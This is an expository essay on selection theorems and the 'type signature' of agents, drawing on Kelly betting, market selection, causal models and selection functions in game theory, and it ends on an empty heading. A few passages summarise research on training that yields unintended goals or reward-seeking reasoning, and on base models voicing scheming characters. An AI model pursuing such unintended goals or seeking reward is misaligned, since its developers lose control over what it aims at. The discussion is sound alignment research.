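# Agent type signatures and selection theorems

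## What a selection theorem claims: pressure, environments and conclusion

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the kind of system produced by a process that keeps or changes systems according to how well they perform. Natural selection, neural network training and competition between firms are all such processes. Each acts on a system's design only through its performance. If most designs cannot perform well, and a proof shows that the designs that do perform well all share some feature, then we can predict that feature without following the process in detail.

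AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They hope to learn from selection theorems whether a trained system will contain a goal, a model of its surroundings or separable parts, and what kind of object each of these will be. They call the answer the agent's type signature, after the programming term for a declaration of what a function takes in and returns. An agent here is any system that receives observations and acts on them, such as an animal, a program or a company.

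The processes differ a good deal. In evolution, organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, needs no population. A network's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, and a loss function scores its errors. At each step, the training program computes how the loss would change with each parameter and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Selection by profit works by moving resources. A firm that earns more than its rivals can reinvest and attract investors, while a firm that keeps losing money runs out of capital.

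Economists relied on selection by profit long before anyone spoke of selection theorems. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) trace the argument to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who wrote in the early 1950s. Friedman used it to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. Managers may not calculate how to maximise profits, but the firms that prosper will be those that happen to act as if their managers did. Alchian added that the winner only has to beat its actual competitors, however poor they are, and this qualification applies to every kind of selection.

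An exact statement of any such claim uses a few standard terms. An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions open to the agent, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent may see the state itself or only observations that depend on it. A policy π gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, for each history of observations. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the value V(π, E) of a policy in environment E is the average of that number over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Regret is the shortfall from the best available policy:

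regret(π, E) = max over π′ of V(π′, E) − V(π, E)

An optimal policy has zero regret. Evolution and training rarely produce one, so it is more realistic to describe a selected system as having low regret.

### The aims of the 2021 programme

The term "selection theorem" comes from John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*, a September 2021 post on the Alignment Forum. Several such theorems already existed in separate fields, including results on betting, results on controlling machines, and the coherence theorems, which connect avoiding wasteful choices with maximising expected utility. Wentworth proposed to treat them as one family, repair their gaps and look for more. He expected most new theorems to each settle one narrow aspect of an agent, and the core ideas to eventually merge into a few fundamental theorems, or even one.

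In the discussion under the post, he put the study of human values first among the uses of selection theorems. A program that infers what people want from what they do needs assumptions about how wants lead to actions, because many combinations of goals and mistakes fit the same behaviour. The usual assumption, that people maximise a utility function, describes them poorly. Because natural selection produced humans, a theorem about what it produces might supply a better assumption.

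Unintended goals came next in Wentworth's order. Training can in principle produce a network containing an agent whose own aims differ from the aim the developers trained the network for. A selection theorem could identify the training conditions under which this is likely and describe what to look for inside the network. Wentworth thought the lack of such a description was the main obstacle to progress on the problem.

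One reader doubted that theorems were the right tool for describing people, because someone modelling human beliefs can treat them as a list of propositions for one purpose and as probabilities for another, choosing whichever format is convenient. Wentworth answered that the system being modelled limits the choice. If a forecast has two widely separated peaks, summarising it as one best estimate with a margin of error will mislead readers. That seems right, but it only shows that some formats fit badly. Showing that a particular format fits well requires a theorem or a measurement, and in 2021 there were few of either for human values.

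### Pressure, environments, conclusion

Every selection theorem has the same outline. Under a given selection pressure and in a given class of environments, the systems that do well have a certain property. The property may concern any part of the type signature, including how an agent's components represent things, connect with one another and relate to the underlying physical system. Many theorems cover only the agent's behavior, not its internal mechanism.

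A selection theorem need not mention selection. It may be about all optimal policies, most of them, or those that stay good under small changes to the design. Anyone who uses the result then has to add the claim that some actual process reaches such policies.

How much has to be added depends on whether the selection pressure is given as a mechanism or only as a criterion. A selection *mechanism* is a process with definite steps, such as natural selection or gradient descent on a given loss. A selection *criterion* is a condition that identifies the winners without describing how they came to win, such as "accepts no set of bets that is certain to lose money". Every mechanism has at least an implicit criterion (for natural selection, leaving descendants), but a criterion may be given without any mechanism.

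Criteria make proofs easier, because a mathematician can start with the property of interest and work backwards to a condition that forces it. Applying the theorem is then harder, because someone must argue that evolution or training really enforces that condition. Working backwards can also make the argument circular. For example, if the criterion is that an agent must report accurate probabilities, a proof that the selected agents have probabilities to report proves little.

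The class of environments is one of a selection theorem's premises, so "in a broad class of environments" does not mean that the theorem applies widely. Selection removes a defect only if some environment penalises it, so a proof that the winners are free of a family of defects has to assume environments that penalise each one. A wider class therefore makes the theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, since the real process must have exposed its systems to all of those environments, or at least enough of them. The most useful theorem would assume the smallest class that still guarantees the conclusion.

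The variety of environments can also change which kind of agent training favours. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy model of reinforcement learning, in which a system's actions earn numerical rewards and training strengthens whatever earned them. A system might score well by reasoning about what will earn reward, or through behaviours that earn it without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training favours the reward-seeking reasoning. Even when this reasoning starts out rarer, it still comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, and the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. A toy model is weak evidence about any particular AI system, but this one has all three parts of the outline, and its conclusion concerns the sort of unintended goal that Wentworth had in mind.

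*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why it matters which of the two wins. Systems that behave almost identically in training can act very differently in deployment, depending on what motivated them. The post also concedes that a model based on selection alone omits how an AI's own reflection affects its motivations.

### A worked case: the Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet, is simple enough to follow from premises to conclusion. *The Kelly Criterion*, an introduction to the rule, uses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Bets pay even odds, so a winning $1 bet earns $1. The player starts with $100 and has 300 tosses. A player who bets $1 on heads every time can expect to gain $60. Betting a fraction of current wealth does far better, because the bets grow with the winnings.

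The state of this environment is the bettor's wealth, and the action is the fraction f that the bettor stakes on heads. Wealth is then multiplied by 1 + f with probability 0.6 and by 1 − f with probability 0.4. After N rounds with H heads and T tails,

W_N = W_0 × (1 + f)^H × (1 − f)^T

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, took the logarithm of this expression and divided by N. By the law of large numbers the share of heads approaches 0.6, so the growth rate per round approaches, with probability one,

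g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The maximum is where the derivative is zero, at 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. A bettor who stakes 20% of current wealth each time has a growth rate of about 0.0201. In a typical run of 500 rounds, with 300 heads and 200 tails, this stake multiplies the starting sum by roughly 23,600. Kelly's formula gives the following results for this and other stakes.

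| Share of wealth staked | Log growth per round | Typical multiple after 500 rounds | Expected multiple after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | 1,850 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | 23,600 | 330 million |
| 40% | −0.0024 | 0.29 | 5 × 10^16 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 4 × 10^39 |

Expected wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.2f each round, so a bettor who wants to maximise it stakes everything and loses it all on the first tail. The chance of lasting ten rounds is 0.6%. The enormous expected value in the last row comes entirely from the single sequence of 500 heads, which has a probability of about 10^−111. Perhaps more surprisingly, the bettor in the 40% row also loses wealth in the typical run, even though every bet is favourable.

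The pressure is long-run growth of wealth. The environments are repeated, independent bets in which the bettor can reinvest any fraction of the winnings. The conclusion is that the bettors who do best act as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth. Kelly was explicit that this has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. The logarithm appears because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies. If the best stake is 20%, a gambler who bets that much out of habit does exactly as well as one who calculates it.

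That habit suffices because there is only one coin. If the coins instead vary, and the bettor can observe each one's probability p of landing heads, always above one half, then the best stake is 2p − 1 and a fixed 20% does worse. A bettor who does well across this wider class must vary the stake with p. The theorem's conclusion is therefore stronger, but it requires the assumption that bettors faced many different coins.

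Kelly's guarantee applies only against rivals who also bet a fixed fraction of their money. He left open how his gambler would fare against more flexible strategies. The phrase "with probability one" also refers to a game that never ends. After 500 rounds, a bettor who stakes 10% still has about one chance in eight of being ahead of one who stakes 20%.

A small change in the environment reverses the result. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest the winnings. His gains now add instead of multiplying, and the law of large numbers applies to their sum. In the first game, a gambler who maximised expected wealth went broke almost at once. Here he bets the full dollar every week, gains 20 cents a week on average with the same coin, and with probability one gets ahead of anyone who regularly bets less.

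### When other investors set the odds

Firms with random profits face much the same problem as a bettor who stakes everything on the coin. Blume and Easley report a result by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they will pay to their owners. Such a firm pays out whatever it holds above a certain reserve, and a run of losses eventually exhausts the reserve and bankrupts it. Other rules give a firm some chance of surviving for ever, so Friedman's argument fails here.

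Kelly's coin pays the same odds whatever the bettor does, but prices in financial markets depend on what everyone else is buying, so each investor is part of the others' environment. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) asked whether markets shift wealth towards investors with accurate beliefs. Their answer depends on whether the market is complete, which means, roughly, that for every possible event investors can trade a claim that pays out if it happens. Any two people who disagree about the future can then bet against each other.

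*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) uses a two-outcome example to show how selection works in the complete case. The outcomes are heads and tails of the same 0.6 coin, and one claim pays on heads and the other on tails. Each investor has logarithmic utility and saves a fraction β of wealth every period, where β is the discount factor, the weight the investor puts on next period's consumption relative to this period's. Investors split their savings between the two claims in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails. This is Kelly's rule again, because opposite bets cancel and putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails amounts to a net stake of 20% on heads.

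The price of each claim then equals the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. When heads comes up, the ratio of two investors' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to heads. The odds between two hypotheses change in the same way under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. Prices therefore move like the forecasts of a single Bayesian whose hypotheses are the investors' beliefs and whose probabilities for those hypotheses are the investors' wealth shares.

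Suppose one investor believes the true probability, 0.6, and another believes 0.5. The logarithm of the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's rises on average by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201 per period, which is again the Kelly growth rate. If they start with equal wealth, then after 500 periods with typical outcomes the first investor is about 23,600 times as rich as the second.

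The general result for fixed beliefs uses a survival index,

s_i = ln β_i − D_i

where D_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of investor i's beliefs from the truth, a standard measure of inaccuracy that is zero only for correct beliefs. (The 0.0201 in the example is the second investor's D.) In the long run the consumption of any investor whose index falls short of the highest one shrinks to nothing. Attitude to risk does not enter the index. With complete markets and equally patient investors, accurate beliefs win whether their holder is bold or timid.

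Blume and Easley explain that investors with different fixed beliefs each regard the long-run futures the others expect as practically impossible. Each therefore trades consumption in futures that seem impossible for more in futures that seem likely. Only the investor with correct beliefs ends up owning claims on the future that occurs, regardless of the degree of risk aversion.

Patience does enter the index, and it can outweigh accuracy. An investor who believes 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.95 loses out to one who believes 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.98. The result also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. If they grow or shrink without limit, attitude to risk can affect survival. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the 2006 paper's theorems, in a setting where investors both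 learn and differ in patience. The error does not affect the result for fixed beliefs, which follows separately from the law of large numbers.

In incomplete markets, the advantage of accurate beliefs can disappear. Blume and Easley construct a case in which two equally patient investors can buy only one asset, which doubles the money put into it each period. One investor knows this, and the other wrongly believes that it triples. Both have square-root utility, so they save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate investor saves a quarter of current wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths. Since savings double and neither investor has any later income, the accurate investor's wealth falls to half of its previous level each period, and the optimist's falls to three quarters. The ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate investor's rises by a factor of 1.5 per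 period, and nine periods after the two were equal, the accurate investor holds about 2.5% of their combined wealth.

Blume and Easley worked backwards from this outcome to choose the numbers, and they call the example contrived, but one such case is enough to refute the general claim. The accurate investor loses because the market offers no way to bet against the optimist. In a more elaborate version from the 2006 paper, adding the missing financial claims drives the optimist out instead. The shape of the utility function also matters in the incomplete market, although it did not in the complete one. With logarithmic utility, an investor's saving rate does not depend on the expected return, so the two investors would have kept pace with each other indefinitely.

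## What the type signature of an agent is

In programming, a function with the type signature number → number takes a number and returns a number. "Add 1" has this signature, and so does "multiply by 2", an example from *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to Wentworth's programme. The signature doesn't specify which function it is, but it does rule out any function that returns a sentence.

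The introduction applies the idea to cleaning robots. One robot's decision-making part outputs English phrases such as "pick up mop", which its motors cannot use, so the robot stands beside the mop repeating them. Another robot's only record of its surroundings is the current camera image. If someone holds a photograph of a different room in front of the camera, the robot starts behaving as if it were in that room. The same format would work well for Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything a player needs to know, so whether a signature is good depends on the environment.

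### Representation, interfaces and embedding

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth splits an agent's type signature into three parts. Representation covers what components the agent has and what mathematical object can represent each one. Interfaces are what passes between the components, and between the agent and its environment. Embedding is how this abstract description relates to the low-level system that implements it, such as a brain or a computer.

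His example is a Bayesian expected-utility maximiser that meets the world only through bets. It has two components, a probability distribution P and a utility function u, and both apply to the outcomes of bets. Observations come in and change P by Bayes' rule. What goes out is the bet b with the highest value of

Σ P(o) × u(b, o), summed over the possible outcomes o

Suppose this bettor cares only about money and thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80% of the time. The bettor's probability of heads is then 0.65, so the bettor turns down a ticket that costs 67 cents and pays $1 on heads. After one toss lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of heads on the next toss to about 0.685, so the bettor buys the same ticket.

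The answer to the embedding question is minimal. The environment affects the agent only through the bets on offer, and the physical system has to make the choices that the formula gives. P and u need not exist anywhere inside the system.

### A function from models to actions

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a much shorter signature, (A → B) → A, in a post of the same name. A stands for the agent's possible actions and B for the possible outcomes. A → B is a model of which outcome each action leads to, and the agent takes in such a model and returns an action. Garrabrant calls this the type of agency, or doing things on purpose. One function of this type is argmax, which takes in a rule for scoring options and returns the option with the highest score. Mathematicians study functions of this type under the name "selection functions".

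Suppose a driver can use a bridge or a tunnel and will arrive either on time or late. Four models are possible: both routes are fast enough, only the bridge is, only the tunnel is, or neither is. The driver's type signature requires a choice of route for each model. Since there are only two routes, at least two models must lead to the same choice. Whenever more than one outcome is possible, there are more models than actions, so the outer arrow loses information about the model.

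A driver who takes the bridge under all four models also has the type (A → B) → A, and so does a rock, if lying still counts as its action. We therefore learn little about a system from its type alone, and need to know whether and how its action changes when the model changes.

An agent's model can also be wrong. A commenter on the post distinguished the outcome an agent aims at from the outcome it gets. If k is the agent, f is its model and t is the true relation between actions and outcomes, the agent aims at f(k(f)) but gets t(k(f)).

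### An arrow that physics does not contain

In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant described agency as time travel, because the consequence of an action seems to cause the action that precedes it. Physical causes do not work backwards. A bridge closure at noon cannot make a driver turn off at eleven, but a forecast of the closure heard at ten can, even if the bridge then stays open. Garrabrant's solution is that an abstract model of the consequences comes causally before the action, which comes before the physical consequences.

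A causal diagram shows variables as nodes and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. It can contain the arrow from action to outcome, but it cannot show that this arrow itself influences the action. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth therefore draws the agent's model as a cloud around part of the diagram, with an arrow running from the cloud to the action. The action depends on a model of the later nodes, not on the nodes themselves, so the diagram contains no closed loop.

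The cloud affects a diagram's predictions only when someone intervenes. Wentworth imagines an investor who can invest anywhere from $0 to $1 and receives a payout that depends on the amount. One diagram treats the investment as a fixed number that happens to be the best choice, and another treats it as computed from the model. Both predict the same behaviour as long as nothing changes. If someone fixes the payout so that it no longer depends on the investment, the first diagram predicts the same investment as before, while the second predicts that the investor will keep the money once the model reflects the change.

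Low-level physics has no clouds, so Wentworth expects them to appear only when we describe a system more coarsely. In his partial example, several instruments measure one hidden quantity with small errors, and a detector lights up if any reading is far from the rest. The detector stays off in normal operation but lights up if someone sets one reading by hand. At a coarser level, it behaves as if it were checking the causal diagram for a missing arrow. This gives an arrow out of a cloud but not yet an agent, because the detector's output lies outside the model it depends on. Wentworth conjectures that whole agents emerge in the same way.

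### Thermostat, bacterium, market, language model

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of interference to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, those figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this should choose left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

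A thermostat fails the test. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The claim that a thermostat has the signature, in the sense that its action depends on how actions affect the room, is therefore substantive but false. Kenton and colleagues add that designers who knew about the rewired heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts the policy to a changed environment, but the policy stops adapting once it is frozen.

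The bacterium *E. coli* is a harder case. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explains how it finds sugar. Sensors on the cell's surface respond to sugar, but their signal returns to its baseline if the concentration stays constant, so the signal tracks whether sugar is rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, and stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if it is falling. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their models are sets of equations with a few feedback loops.

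Wentworth discussed with Edouard Harris, a reader of his 2021 post on the theorems he expected, what would justify calling *E. coli* an approximate Bayesian expected-utility maximiser. He said that some choices of world model and utility function make the claim trivial, since anyone can assign the highest utility to whatever the bacterium does, and the same works for a rock. He wanted to know the sense in which the claim is true of *E. coli* but not of a rock. He thought the coherence theorems could supply it, because they start from a condition that a system can fail, which is that no other strategy does better in one possible world without doing worse in another. A rock fails this condition if there is any resource it could gain without giving up anything else.

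The theorems also tie the probabilities to behaviour, which Wentworth illustrated with share options. Suppose a share will end the month at a whole number of dollars, and options to buy it at $99, $100 and $101 cost $2.50, $1.90 and $1.40. Buying the first and third and selling two of the second costs 10 cents and pays $1 only if the share ends at exactly $100. The market-implied probability of that price is therefore 10%, leaving interest aside. For an organism, the trade-offs it accepts would replace the prices. If no single set of probabilities and utilities fits them all, the claim about *E. coli* is false. Wentworth did not report that the bacterium had passed this demanding test. The single cell probably does no better than the thermostat on Kenton and colleagues' test, since it would presumably go on following sugar that had stopped feeding it, though its lineage might adapt given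 enough generations.

A financial market as a whole may have no utility function, even if nobody can extract free money from it. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth recalls reasoning that the coherence theorems should give such a market a utility function, but economists had already proved that even an ideal market need not have one. Its exchange rates can depend on how it reached its current holdings, because trading redistributes wealth among the traders.

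For example, suppose one trader always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google, and another does the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each company. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left the first trader with five sixths of the wealth, two thirds of the total wealth is in Apple, and one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no single utility function over those holdings gives both rates. This refutes one detailed signature. The looser signature (A → B) → A is harder to test here, because someone must first decide what counts as the market's action.

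Developers train a base language model only to predict the next piece of text, before any further training turns it into an assistant. Such a model can write the lines of a scheming character without scheming itself. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* distinguishes goal-seeking in the text from goal-seeking by the model. Saying that the model has an agent's type signature means claiming that it chooses words because of their consequences.

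A model completing a couplet could improvise until the last word, or it could settle on a rhyme early and choose the words in between to reach it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested which happens by altering the internal activity of 23 open models at the end of the first line, pushing it towards a different rhyme. The second line then tended to end on the new rhyme, and the words leading up to it changed as well. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with only a billion parameters.

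Other experiments make that doubtful. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) counted a model as planning only if suppressing its representation of a future word removed that word and changed the words before it. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, met this standard on some programming tasks, even in its base version, but it chose its rhyme without planning ahead. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that activity to produce the rhyme. The others kept drawing on the word they had to rhyme with. Some of Maar and colleagues' interventions altered the model's representation of that word, which would change the rhyme even in a model that hadn't planned it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), larger Qwen-3 models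 changed their rhyme when steered, but there was little sign that they chose the earlier words to fit it.

Even a fully planned rhyme is an outcome within the text, and a predictor need not steer events outside it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design that can forecast the effects of its own published forecasts, but no training signal favours forecasts for their effects. The design has the inner arrow, A → B, but lacks the outer one. Ordinary pretraining on a fixed body of text does not reward effects on the world either, so the claim is probably false for a base model.

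### Whether "agent" is too narrow a target

In a review under *Selection Theorems*, a reviewer writing as DragonGod took base language models as a reason to widen the programme. DragonGod argues that the coherence theorems went wrong by assuming preferences that never change, do not depend on the path taken and rank every pair of options. Humans and markets do not fit those assumptions, and a theory built around agents might repeat the mistake with AI systems. Describing a calculator as an agent, for example, does not help predict what it will display. DragonGod would instead study "artifacts", meaning anything an optimisation process produces, including a brain, a trained network and a sorting algorithm. Some theorems would reason from the process to its products, and others from a product back to the objectives that could have produced it.

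This danger applies to any theorem that assumes an agent at the outset. It is smaller for a theorem that starts from all policies and proves that the good ones are agents, and Wentworth's own open questions include whether a selected system has goals or a world model at all. Widening the target also has a drawback. DragonGod's examples of artifacts include 1.41421356237, an approximation to the square root of 2 produced by Newton's method, and a theorem that covers both that number and a brain is unlikely to reveal much about either.

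### Whether the observer chooses the signature

Charlie Steiner, the reader who wanted to choose whichever format for human beliefs was convenient, raised a more basic objection. Leonard Savage's decision theory assumes that for any two actions there is a third that matches one of them in some circumstances and the other in the rest. People consider far fewer actions than this requires. Steiner also could not see how a theorem would settle a disagreement between a researcher who wants a ranking of actions and one who wants a utility function with a world model. He expected researchers to state directly what they need from a model, such as a way to compare two models' ratings of the same future.

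Wentworth answered that both researchers should start from the form that natural selection produced and compute what they want from it as an approximation. Otherwise the format may mislead them, as in his example of the two-peaked forecast. Steiner then gave an example that supports Wentworth's case. If programmers label some parameters of a system "world model" and others "preferences", then train the whole system only to reduce its errors, the contents may not match the labels after training.

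Steiner's side has since gained support. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that calling a system an agent requires first choosing where its boundary lies, which variables count as causes of its actions, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. On one such choice, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) likewise treats an agent's goals and beliefs as attributions by an observer, and another observer might attribute different ones.

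Choosing a frame does not determine the answer, however. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. But once someone draws the boundary around the thermostat alone, rewiring the heater has a definite result, regardless of what the observer wants. Steiner is right that people choose the question, but Wentworth needs only the weaker claim that, for a given question, some signatures make false predictions.

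## Agents as selection functions

Before Garrabrant wrote about the type (A → B) → A, Escardó and Oliva had developed a mathematical theory of it for games and mathematical proofs in *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction* (2009). They write the type as (X → R) → X, where X is a set of options and R is a set of outcomes, and call any function of this type a selection function. "Selection" here means choosing an option, not selection by evolution or training. The theory explains how a way of choosing relates to a goal, and what happens when several choosers act in turn.

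### Choices and the goals they attain

A later overview by Escardó and Oliva, *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, starts with a driver deciding where to buy petrol. A function p gives the price p(x) at each station x. A driver who always goes to the cheapest station has a selection function ε, which takes the whole price list p and returns a station ε(p). If prices change, p changes and the driver may go elsewhere, but ε stays the same. Given a list of hotel prices, the same rule would find the cheapest hotel.

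A quantifier φ takes in the same p but returns an outcome instead of an option, so its type is (X → R) → R. It represents the outcome the agent wants, given what each option leads to. The name comes from logic, where "for all" and "there exists" take in a property and return true or false. A selection function ε attains the quantifier φ if, for every p,

φ(p) = p(ε(p))

In words, the option that ε chooses always leads to the outcome that φ asks for. The standard example is argmax, which attains max. If three options pay 2, 7 and 5, then max returns 7, argmax returns the second option, and the second option pays 7. (When options tie, argmax needs some fixed rule for picking one of them.)

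Some quantifiers return outcomes that no option gives. If every option leads to the same outcome r, an attainable quantifier has to return r. A quantifier that always returns 0 is therefore not attainable, because it returns 0 even when every option gives 1. The average can also be unattainable. If two options give 0 and 1, the average is one half, which neither option gives. But if the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1 and the outcome varies continuously, the mean value theorem guarantees that some option gives exactly the average, so a selection function can attain it.

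Conversely, every selection function ε attains the φ defined by φ(p) = p(ε(p)).

### Backward induction as a product

Now suppose that one player chooses x from X using ε, and another player sees x and chooses y from Y using δ. The outcome p(x, y) depends on both choices. Escardó and Oliva combine the two selection functions into a product, ε ⊗ δ, which returns a pair of moves. Writing y ↦ p(x, y) for the function that sends each y to p(x, y) while x stays fixed, the definition is

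reply(x) = δ(y ↦ p(x, y))

x* = ε(x ↦ p(x, reply(x)))

(ε ⊗ δ)(p) = (x*, reply(x*))

For example, suppose the first player chooses a or b to maximise the payoff, and the second player chooses c or d to minimise it.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 4 |

The calculation starts with the last move. After a, the minimiser would choose d, which gives 1. After b, the minimiser would choose c, which gives 2. The maximiser is therefore choosing between 1 and 2, and takes b. The product returns (b, c), with value 2.

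Other pairs of players get other results from the same table. Two maximisers would play (b, d), which gives 4, and two minimisers would play (a, d), which gives 1. A minimiser followed by a maximiser would play (a, c), which gives 3. This last case is the driver's situation if the station's owner decides which fuel to sell. The driver's best plan is then to go to the station whose most expensive fuel is cheapest.

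Game theorists call this method backward induction. To see why it gives the right value, let ε attain φ and δ attain ψ. Because reply(x) is δ's choice, p(x, reply(x)) equals ψ(y ↦ p(x, y)). Because x* is ε's choice, the final outcome equals φ applied to the function x ↦ p(x, reply(x)). Substituting one into the other gives

p(x*, reply(x*)) = φ(x ↦ ψ(y ↦ p(x, y)))

In the example, the right-hand side is the maximum over rows of the minimum over columns, which is 2. The argument uses only attainment, so it works for any attainable goals. Repeating the product extends it to any fixed number of moves. If each player maximises their own payoff, the resulting play is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

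The product of selection functions works even for games with no fixed limit on their length, provided that the outcomes are discrete and that finitely many moves settle the outcome of every play. A similar product of quantifiers may not exist for such games. Suppose the outcomes are whole numbers, and the quantifier at every move returns r + 1 when all options give r. Then the value at the first move would have to be 1 more than the value at the second, 2 more than the value at the third, and so on without end, which is impossible for a whole number. Attainable quantifiers avoid this problem because they must return r when all options give r.

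All of this assumes that players see every earlier move. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) notes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma does not meet this assumption, because the players move simultaneously in each round. For such rounds, the paper defines a "sum" of selection functions, which requires selection functions that can return several acceptable options.

### Choosers that do not maximise

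*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) uses this more permissive kind of selection function to describe people who do not behave like the maximisers in economics textbooks. The function's type is (X → R) → P(X), where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. It attains a goal if every option it selects leads to an outcome that satisfies the goal. An agent that cannot rank two outcomes can accept both, whereas a utility function must give one a higher value or give both the same value.

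One example is an agent that always orders the second most expensive wine. If the wines cost $20, $30 and $50, the agent orders the $30 wine. If the restaurant adds an $80 wine, the agent switches to the $50 wine. No fixed ranking of wines and prices can explain both orders, because the agent prefers the $30 wine to the $50 wine in the first case and the reverse in the second.

Another agent takes the most profitable legal option unless some illegal option pays more than a threshold, in which case it considers every option. With a threshold of $1 million, this agent ignores a crime worth $900,000 but considers one worth $1.1 million. A third agent wants to go to whichever beach has the most roads leading to it, in case of traffic jams. Its goal depends on how many options lead to each outcome, as well as on which outcomes are possible. A satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term for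 an agent that settles for good enough, might accept every option with a payoff of at least 10, or any option if none has a payoff that high.

The voter who wants to have voted for the winner is even further from the textbook model of an agent. Suppose this voter is one of three judges choosing between contestants A and B by majority vote. The options and the outcomes are the same set, {A, B}, and p maps each vote the voter could cast to the resulting winner. The acceptable votes are the fixed points of p, the votes x for which p(x) = x. If the other judges both vote for A, A wins regardless, and only a vote for A is acceptable. If they split, the voter decides the contest, and either vote is acceptable.

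A list of acceptable outcomes cannot express the goal of backing the winner, because when two judges back A, the outcome is A whichever way the third votes. In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) define a quantifier equilibrium, in which every player finds the *outcome* acceptable given what the others did, and a selection equilibrium, in which every player finds their own *choice* acceptable. When three judges all want to back the winner, all eight combinations of votes are quantifier equilibria, including those in which one judge backed the loser. Only the two unanimous votes are selection equilibria, which is the right result because only then has every judge backed the winner. For players who maximise payoffs, both definitions reduce to Nash equilibrium.

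The voter can be modelled as a maximiser if the outcome includes the voter's own vote, with utility 1 for voting for the winner and 0 for voting for the loser. Nardo (2023), in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, generalises this: replacing each outcome p(x) with the pair (x, p(x)) turns any such agent into one that cares only about outcomes. Whether an agent is a consequentialist therefore depends on what the modeller counts as a consequence. No ranking of pairs fits the wine drinker's choices, so the outcome would have to include the whole menu. But once outcomes include the whole of p, every selection function becomes a maximiser, because we can assign utility 1 to whatever the agent chooses and 0 to everything else.

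Hedges and colleagues accept that such redescriptions are possible. They object that the economist has to work out who wins under every combination of votes and fill in the payoffs by hand, whereas the fixed-point rule expresses the goal directly and works unchanged for a contest with twenty judges. This is a good reason to prefer their notation, but it does not show that no maximiser could behave as the voter does.

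Nardo gives a stronger reason for the wider type. A group of maximisers has this type even when the group itself is not a maximiser. For any game, the players' equilibria form a set of joint options, so the group as a whole has a selection function of the permissive kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, two maximisers both defect although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, the group's set of acceptable joint options is empty.

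A group of consequentialist agents may not itself be consequentialist. Nardo imagines two children with a cookie each. If only the girl is awake, she takes both cookies. If only the boy is awake, he gets both children into trouble. If both are awake or both are asleep, each keeps one cookie. Both being awake is an equilibrium, since either child would lose by falling asleep, but both being asleep is not, since the girl would gain by waking up. The two situations lead to the same outcome, but the group's selection function accepts only the equilibrium. Utility functions could therefore describe each child but not the pair.

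### Why the type does not define agency

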